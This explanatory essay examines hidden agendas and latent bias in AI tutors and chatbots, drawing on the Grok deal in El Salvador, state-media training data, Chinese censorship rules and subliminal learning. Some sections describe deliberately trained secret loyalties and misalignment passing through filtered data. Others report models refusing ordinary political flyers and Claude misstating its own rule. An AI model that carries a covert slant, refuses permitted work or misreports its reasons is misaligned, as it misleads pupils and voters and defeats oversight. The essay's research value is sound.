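# Hidden agendas and systematic distortion in AI that teaches or informs

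## What it means for a teaching AI to have a hidden agenda

An AI system that teaches or informs has a hidden agenda when someone has deliberately given it an aim that shapes its answers and nobody has disclosed that aim to its users. A latent bias is a consistent tilt in the answers that nobody intended, usually inherited from the system's training. "Slant" covers any consistent tilt, whatever its cause. The distinction between a hidden agenda and a latent bias matters because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now tutor schoolchildren, summarise history and answer voters' questions. A reader usually cannot tell from a lopsided paragraph alone whether somebody intended the slant.

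### A national tutor in El Salvador

On 11 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the government of El Salvador announced that they would bring the chatbot Grok into the country's state schools. xAI (2025) said the programme would reach more than 5,000 public schools and over one million pupils within two years, and promised "adaptive, curriculum-aligned tutoring" that would adjust to each pupil's pace and level. xAI planned to develop the system jointly with El Salvador and to draw from it datasets and methods for classrooms elsewhere. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation". According to Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, the partners also committed to setting up frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, and presented Grok as putting objectivity and truthfulness first.

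Some of the unease was about the chatbot. Newsday noted that xAI had earlier that year taken down Grok posts that appeared to praise Hitler. The rest was about the government. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted that Bukele was already changing the schools in other ways, with new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on inclusive language. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* cited unnamed critics who feared control, surveillance and ideological influence under a president with a record of mass incarceration. In *La IA en la educación salvadoreña*, the Salvadoran academic Enríquez (2025) examined the government's publicity for the programme and wrote of its "strategic silences". These objections are about what the arrangement makes possible and are not evidence that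 any pupil has received a slanted lesson.

By late 2026 the programme had outgrown its pilot but was well short of what xAI had announced. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reported that the wider school reform grew from ten schools in 2024 to 1,000 in October 2026, with a goal of about 500,000 pupils, half the number in xAI's announcement. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reported in September that Bukele wants the reform in every public school within 18 months, which would be about March 2028, a few months after xAI's two years run out. There is also outside money and support from a World Bank programme for learning and school technology, approved in March 2026, that covers grades 2 to 11 (World Bank, 2026).

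It is hard to establish how much of this is Grok, and a school in the reform may or may not have a Grok tutor. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), a promotional article from El Salvador in English, lists Grok beside two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. On 30 August 2026, Musk wrote that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador". Martínez (2026) quoted the post in *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*, along with Bukele's promise of great news within a week.

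In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools sat PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for individual schools, and scored close to the 2022 German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. Carranza reported that Bukele himself said the schools were not a representative sample, since the government had picked places with adequate buildings, internet connections and willing communities, and that the tutors alone did not explain the scores. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the pilot had been running for a little over a year, so it also began before the xAI agreement. The results are close to irrelevant to the question of slant, because a tutor could raise every mathematics score in the country and still give a one-sided account of the government.

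### How a chatbot tutor is made

Suppose a Salvadoran pupil asks an AI tutor whether the government's campaign against the gangs has worked. The tutor's answer depends on decisions that different people made at different times, some of them years earlier.

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in each passage of a vast body of text. If most of that text praises or condemns the campaign, the model's answer starts out leaning the same way. The developer chooses the text, but there is too much of it for any staff to read.

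The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on sample answers and rewards the kinds of answer it prefers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant with settled habits. It affects whether the model offers both sides of a dispute, which questions it declines, and how confident it sounds. Developers introduce policies such as political even-handedness at this stage, and they could also introduce an aim they would rather not make public.

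The operator, which may be a company, a school or a ministry, then builds a product on the finished model. Its main tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user does not usually see. A ministry might tell the tutor to keep to the national curriculum, use short sentences and avoid party politics. Because the model does not need retraining, an operator can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and change the tutor's answers in every classroom at once.

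Many products also use retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages or documents while the model is answering. For the question about gangs, it might fetch a ministry's homicide figures or a human rights group's report on prisons. The developer or the operator decides where the software may search, but whoever publishes the pages controls their content.

Some chatbots keep a memory of the user. ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to tailor later ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from a test of how this affects political answers. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same political questions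 through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated the partisan lean of each answer, with no information about the memory setting. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or somewhat under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This small shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised; the raters found an open recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

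Even with memory turned off, the model often still has access to the user's full name, rough location and some usage data, as the Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out. The pupil who asks about the gangs may therefore get a different answer from the pupil at the next desk, and neither will see the other's.

### Four explanations for a one-sided answer

Suppose a Catholic school instructs its AI ethics tutor to teach church doctrine on marriage, and explains this on the login page and in a letter to parents. The tutor's viewpoint is declared, and families who dislike it can argue with the school or go elsewhere. A supplier then copies the same instructions into a product that it sells to state schools as a general ethics tutor. Pupils in both places could read the same answers, yet only the state-school product has a hidden agenda. The difference lies in what people were told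 about the tutor, so studying its answers would not reveal it.

A teaching AI has a hidden agenda only if it has an undisclosed aim that is deliberate and has some effect. A system prompt that tells a model to flatter a minister is a failed attempt if the model ignores it. Deliberate steering that is disclosed does not count either. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to adapt its service for schools so that it replies to pupils with questions instead of direct answers. Somebody chose that behaviour and it shapes what pupils read, but it is public, and its purpose is to make them think.

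Latent bias involves no such choice. A history tutor might tell the story of a colonial war largely from the coloniser's side because most of the text about that war is in the coloniser's language. Nobody at the developer or the school wanted this, and they may not have noticed it. The drift towards the user's own party in the Princeton test may also be latent bias. The test could not establish what anyone at OpenAI intended, but it is simpler to explain the drift as a side effect of a feature that fits answers to the user than as a plan to tell Democrats and Republicans different things.

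Honest error has no aim and no consistent direction. A *Washington Post* test of AI voter guides in October 2026 found that chatbots had invented electoral races and misidentified candidates. An invented race can badly mislead a voter, but if the next mistake is as likely to hurt one side as the other, a large set of answers will show no tilt. Errors that keep hurting the same side amount to a slant, even if each looks innocent.

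A single answer often doesn't reveal political slant. Suppose a pupil asks for a summary of one party's tax plan and gets a list of its benefits, then asks about the rival party's plan and gets its benefits followed by a paragraph of criticism. This is covert political bias, which is unequal treatment of matching topics from opposing political sides without any stated position. Either a hidden agenda or a latent bias can produce it.

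These definitions will be hard to apply to some real cases. A developer that discovers a latent bias and leaves it alone to save money is careless, but one that leaves it alone because the bias suits its interests has adopted an aim, and it hides that aim by staying silent. Disclosure is also a matter of degree. Salvadorans can tell from the phrase "curriculum-aligned" that the tutor follows the state's syllabus, so a lesson that tracks a published syllabus, even a partisan one, comes fairly close to a declared viewpoint. The phrase would not cover a hypothetical unpublished instruction to steer pupils away from criticism of the president, and disclosing that instruction only to the ministry would not help. Because the tutor's users are children, disclosure has to reach parents and teachers to mean much.

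### Who might want a slant, and what each can reach

| Actor | Possible motive | What the actor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Commercial interest, an owner's politics, pressure from a government | Pretraining text, post-training, its own standing instructions, search tools, memory |
| Operator | A sponsor's wishes, its own beliefs, fear of complaints | System prompt, the documents available for retrieval, sometimes further training |
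| State | A favoured national history, protection of officials | Everything an operator can reach where it runs the product; also the curriculum, the law, and official text on the web |
| Outsider who plants data | Propaganda, advertising | Public pages that a developer may collect for training or that retrieval may fetch |

A developer has the deepest influence, because whatever it trains into a model can carry over into every product that operators build on it. Researchers call one version of this a secret loyalty, meaning a deliberately trained, undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. An operator normally influences only the users of its own product, though a national school system's product may be used across the whole country. Outsiders have the least control, because they cannot see the system prompt or know whether a developer will ever collect their pages.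 But they need nobody's permission, and the same planted text may end up in several companies' models.

El Salvador shows how these roles can merge. The state sets the curriculum, helps to develop the system and puts it into schools. Diario La Página's *Nayib Bukele anuncia tutores con inteligencia artificial para nueva escuela* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Bukele told the education minister to install computers and AI tutors immediately in a newly rebuilt rural school. A ministry has some reason to inspect a product it buys from a supplier, but less reason to look for slant in one it helped to develop, especially slant in its own favour. The auditing frameworks that Dinero described would come from the same two partners. This does not prove bad faith on either side, but the partners' reassurances would carry little weight without an outside check.

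### How many people use chatbots for study and politics

Governments and companies tend to announce how many people will have access to AI tools, not how many will use them. Singer listed several such deals: Microsoft tools and training for more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan, and Google's Gemini for more than 100,000 high-school students in Miami. In Estonia, more than 90% of high-schoolers were already using chatbots for schoolwork before the national programme began, according to a poll that helped to prompt it. Teachers use these tools too, so a slant can reach a class through a worksheet that shows no sign of AI. Newsday reported that six in ten of the more than 2,000 US public-school teachers surveyed by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in April 2025 had used AI tools for work during that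 school year.

Estimates of political use vary far more. The Center for Information Technology Policy cited two 2026 figures for the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information: 8% from the Pew Research Center and 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. With roughly 270 million adults in the US, those shares equal about 22 million and 108 million people.

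The Princeton researchers attribute the gap to how the question is asked. Small changes in a question can change such a figure a lot. Someone who typed a candidate's name into a search engine and read the AI summary above the results might say no to a question about chatbots and yes to one about AI. More people will say yes to "have you ever" than to "do you regularly", and some may not count the address of a polling station as "election information". Timing could also matter, since Pew published its figure in June, months before the vote. Search summaries are probably the largest source of undercounting. In 2025, 65% of Americans told Pew that they come across them at least sometimes, and people who never chose to consult an AI about politics may not count reading a summary as using one.

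## How training puts a slant into a model

Developers take most of their pretraining text from the open web, and some publishers put far more there than others. Many independent newspapers keep their articles behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* is among those suing to keep AI companies from using its work. Governments that want people to read their news publish it for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments that control their press have already slanted the answers of widely used commercial models this way. They base this on six linked studies, five of them about China, where they could trace individual newspaper articles back to government scripts.

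### State media in the training data

The first study looked for government text in CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. The researchers compared the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with 530,694 newspaper articles that ran on the central government's orders and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for shared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if they overlapped so heavily that human readers would generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64%.

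The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched. Documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect most of the text.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account for general readers, describes state text as 41 times more common in the collection than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site, and other sites copy Wikipedia too. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state text,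 still a large imbalance.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of it in the companies' models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and counted how often a model produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, since a model would rarely produce such a close match by chance. It does not show whether that text changed any answer about politics.

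### An experiment on one small model

The third study tested that directly. The researchers started with Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain. It had seen very little Chinese text. They gave copies of it extra pretraining, each on one of three sets of documents: news that the Chinese government had scripted, other news from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. Each version then went through the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. A language model acting as judge compared each answer with one from a version without the extra pretraining, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

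If the training had no effect, each version would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two sets of documents shifted the answers in the same direction but less strongly, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general, and the government's scripts added to it. The researchers also trained on 64,000 documents and asked each version in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

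Some of the effect carried over into other languages, most strongly into traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted.

Of the six studies, only this one shows that state text can cause a slant, because it is the only one in which the researchers controlled what the model learned from. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and the most recent training text tends to have the strongest effect. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added weights (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) and leaving the original ones unchanged. The same 6,400 articles might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of words.

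### The same question in two languages

If state media mainly affects answers in its own language, a commercial model should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this, first with human graders. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages, and the researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

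In a larger audit, LLM judges compared answers to questions about China and preferred the Chinese-language answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o graded the OpenAI models and Claude Opus graded the Anthropic ones, so a judge might share the slant it was supposed to detect. The researchers checked a sample against human labels and found that correcting for the judges' errors barely changed the results.

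In the fifth study, the researchers repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed and found the same gap. They also sorted a sample of political requests from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users. Half of these users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a document for work, and only 30% were looking for information or an opinion. A pupil who asks for help with an essay on the National People's Congress may not think of it as a political question.

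In both studies the researchers asked the same question in different languages, so the results show that language changes the answer, but they do not show why. Even Chinese writing free of official influence may be warmer towards China than English writing is, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese.

### Thirty-seven countries, and newer models

The sixth study looked beyond China to 37 countries. The researchers chose countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power. For the countries with the freest press, the answers were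 similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways, including how much text they put online. The researchers ruled out some alternatives. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so those languages don't simply produce more flattering answers about everyone. It also held when they used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison instead of English. They concede that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them.

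Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. El Salvador fits this description poorly because its government writes in Spanish, as do publishers across Spain and most of Latin America, and its press releases must be a tiny part of the Spanish-language web. If Grok has a slant towards the Salvadoran government, the slant probably has another source. An AI tutor that teaches in Turkmen or Vietnamese would be much more exposed to this kind of influence.

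The published results also describe old models. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the human graders in November 2023, most of the larger audits ran in 2024, and the phrase test and the 37-country comparison followed in early 2025. The researchers repeated the work in 2026 and put the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* put the same 828 questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, in English and Chinese, and used a panel of six language models as judges. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found the link with press freedom. Developers have released newer models, but a pattern that lasted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have disappeared in one more generation.

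The new figures are not fully comparable with the old ones. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases, but the researchers also explicitly told the newer models to continue the text and allowed them longer answers, which may account for some of the rise. In both repeated audits, the researchers dropped any question that a model refused in either language. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions in the 37-country comparison, but it matters a good deal for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6%.

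### How a slant can pass from one model to another

Developers also train models on text written by other models, which is called distillation. It is a cheap way to make a small tutor that behaves like a large model. One danger is that a large model that is biased about history will write one-sided lessons and the small model will learn from them. A careful developer could look for those lessons and remove them.

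In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a slant can survive filtering of the training data. They instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numbers in a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal in many different ways, the student chose owls much more often than it had before training. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions.

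The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems instead of listing numbers. It also happened with misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many examples and could not see the trait in them, and the language models they used to search for it could not reliably find it either.

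The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, meaning the same weights before their training diverged. Numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on the same model, but not one built on Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same starting point.

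Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this limit. In a simplified version, let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. If a student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by a small multiple of *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that change and *d* is proportional to *dᵀJᵀJd*, the squared length of *Jd*, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

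The effect occurs with ordinary prose as well as number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Among students trained on the remaining paraphrases, preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The rises were about the same, 18.1 and 12.8 points, when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers in a Llama model and traces it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Investigators with access to a model's internals may be able to look for such a direction.

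Researchers still disagree about how widely this effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the same money-saving method that Waight and colleagues used. If that is right, a developer could avoid the problem by training all of a model's weights, though a small education company may not be able to afford that. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether LoRA caused the effect that Cloud and colleagues reliably found on that service.

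A company that trains a tutor on a larger model's text should first find out whether the two share a base model. If they don't, a slant should pass to the tutor mainly through what the text says, and a reviewer has some chance of spotting it. Deleting every passage about politics might not be enough if they do share one, and the company would do better to test the larger model for slant before using its text. This is all extrapolation, because these experiments passed on a preference for owls and a tendency to misbehave, and none tried to pass on a political slant.

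### Post-training under a state licence

Post-training is a more direct way for a developer, or a government with power over one, to slant a model. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so these rates may not describe current Chinese models.

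Some answers were worse than refusals, because a pupil who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Completely wrong answers made up about 22% of DeepSeek's output, against 6% to 10% for the American models. They may not all be censorship, since models also produce made-up answers about subjects that their training data barely covers. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models on this measure.

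Pan and Xu think training data can explain only part of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Chinese censors have deleted material from the Chinese web for decades, so a model trained mostly on it would know less about protests and dissidents. But when Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, they found that switching language changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from an American model to a Chinese one. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap was much smaller. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or built for different customers, the gap should have been there too.

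Neither comparison quite settles it. The Llama experiment showed that a slant learned from Chinese text can carry over into English, so a model trained on censored text might behave badly in both languages. Censors have also mostly left the less sensitive topics alone, so gaps in the data would produce the same pattern as deliberate training. The American models are better evidence for Pan and Xu's view. The phrase test suggests that OpenAI's models had learned from Chinese state media too, yet they hardly ever refused. Training on that text seems to make a model more favorable to the Chinese government without making it refuse to answer, and developers usually add refusals later, through post-training or a separate filter. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

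Chinese companies have a reason to add a slant to their models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 796 services had completed the filing by the end of February 2026. Each must show users its model's name and filing number.

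The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, explains how the test works. The company submits 2,000 questions covering a list of risks, including political ones, and must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The model must handle at least 90% of the questions acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. The harmless questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks companies most likely write their own. If so, a company could choose easy ones about cooking and sport, and pass with a model that refuses anything close to politics.

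It is less clear how closely companies follow all this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that companies rushing to release new models will heed every guideline. The regulator does enforce some of it. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters. A state licence can therefore shape the pretraining data as well as the post-training, which makes their effects even harder to tell apart from outside.

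These rules are deliberate and public, so for a user in China they come close to a declared viewpoint, although the test questions and keyword lists are secret. But if a school in another country buys a homework app built on a Chinese model, and the supplier never mentions which model it uses, the pupils effectively face a hidden agenda, even if the supplier has no political views.

A pupil could encounter a Chinese model's slant without asking about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 started with Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question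 was about. The models mostly answered questions about food or geography normally, except when the subject was Taiwan.

Language mattered far more here than in Pan and Xu's refusal rates. On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese content displaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. These percentages are rough because CEIAS asked each question once per language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. But the gap between the languages is too large to be due to chance.

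### American models that refuse to criticise some governments

Some American developers' models treat the Chinese and Saudi governments with special care, even though the developers need no licence from either. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) either have no such laws or do not enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from Australia.

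On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. A flyer with no criticism in it also counted as a refusal. Refusal rates differed greatly between models, as the figures for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
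| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models come from the same company and generation and presumably learned from much of the same text, yet one refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. This suggests that the refusals come from post-training, or at least that web text doesn't fully explain them.

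A general sense that some subjects are "sensitive" seems to fit the models' refusals better than knowledge of these countries' censorship laws. The models do mention these laws in some refusals. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, saying it could not violate the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, which punishes such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

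Concern for the user may explain some of it too. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and it didn't indicate that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably assume that the user was going to a protest in Saudi Arabia and might be imprisoned over a flyer. The Oversight Board found signs of such caution when it asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When models advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Caution is a weaker reason for refusing to write a limerick, and most of the models did refuse limericks less often than flyers.

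When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise supporting the governments of the permissive places, so they don't simply favour authoritarian governments. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and usually cited human rights, but it would not write a flyer against Xi Jinping. The slant ran against restrictive governments in opinions and in their favour in flyers, so testing only one would have missed the other.

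### Why the answers do not reveal the cause

An AI tutor might speak more warmly of Vietnam's government in Vietnamese than in English for several reasons. The Vietnamese press may have shaped its pretraining. The developer may have spent less effort on even-handedness in Vietnamese, or may have trained the model to please the authorities so that it could sell there. Or the model itself may be balanced, and the slant may come from pages it fetches while answering. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the different sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language, but the training data could just as easily explain the two percentages on their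 own.

A small gap between languages can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows an unusually small one on questions about China, with the Chinese answer winning only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers are already full of praise. *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model.

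Asking a model to explain its behaviour does not help much. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan, saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As the Oversight Board warns, a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it. The companies have not provided an explanation either. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply, according to Osmonbekov (2026), who covered this study and the one by Waight and colleagues for *Fortune*.

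Intent is the hardest thing to establish. China's propaganda officials scripted those newspaper articles to influence people, presumably Chinese readers, and Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence AI models. The resulting slant in ChatGPT or Claude is a latent bias under the definitions used here, even though it began as propaganda. If a ministry published the same articles to get them into training data, the ministry would have a hidden agenda, but the models might give exactly the same answers. The intent behind the refusals is just as unclear. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, an Oversight Board member who helped lead its study, thinks many of them could come from inadequate checks by the developers rather than deliberate censorship.

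An investigator with access to the model at different stages of its training could learn more about where a slant came from. A slant already present after pretraining probably came from the data, and one that appears only later probably came from post-training. Even then, clumsy safety training and a deliberately trained loyalty could look alike, and telling them apart might require the developer's internal records or an employee willing to talk.

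## How instructions and live sources steer the answers

A model that comes out of training without a slant can still acquire one from its system prompt. Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model then writes its reply roughly a word at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next:

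*P*(next word | system prompt, conversation, reply so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The system prompt always appears to its right, so it can affect every word of every answer, including answers to questions its writer never thought of. An instruction about what to emphasize makes some facts slightly more likely to appear and others slightly less likely, whether the pupil has asked for a lesson, a quiz or comments on an essay.

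Developers also train models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a model that would refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi because its system prompt forbids copyrighted content. Similarly, a pupil who asks for both sides of a story may get only one if the system prompt rules out the other.

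Users see only the conversation. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. They can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting their work from competitors and making it harder for users to get around safety rules. Publishing the prompts wouldn't always help much, because a reader could easily miss one slanted line in a long text. The nine Anthropic prompts that the researchers collected from the company's release notes averaged 11,714 characters, or about 2,000 words.

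A school may not see all of the instructions either. Neumann, Zafar and Singh (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that the developer writes the first instructions and later companies add their own without seeing one another's. A ministry could write a careful prompt for its history tutor without knowing that a supplier's prompt undermines it.

### One question, two instructions

Suppose a pupil asks a history tutor about a 1923 dock strike in the port of Ellery. The port, the strike and the records are all invented, and the records agree on what happened. The employers cut wages by a fifth, and 900 dockers stopped work for seven weeks. Food rotted in the ships, and the price of bread in the town rose by a third. Some strikers threw stones at lorries carrying food. Police fired on a march and killed two dockers. The strike ended when the employers restored half of the cut.

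The tutor's system prompt asks for accurate answers of under 80 words, suitable for 14-year-olds. With that instruction alone, the tutor might write:

> In 1923 the employers at Ellery cut dockers' wages by a fifth, and 900 men stopped work for seven weeks. Food rotted in the ships, and bread prices rose by a third. Some strikers threw stones at food lorries. Police fired on a march and killed two dockers. The strike ended when the employers restored half of the cut.

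Now somebody adds one line to the system prompt: "When a lesson covers a strike, emphasise its effects on the public." The same question might then produce this:

> In 1923 a pay dispute closed the port of Ellery for seven weeks. Food rotted in the ships while families in the town paid a third more for bread. Some strikers threw stones at lorries bringing in food. Two people died during the unrest. The port reopened after the employers and the dockers reached a compromise.

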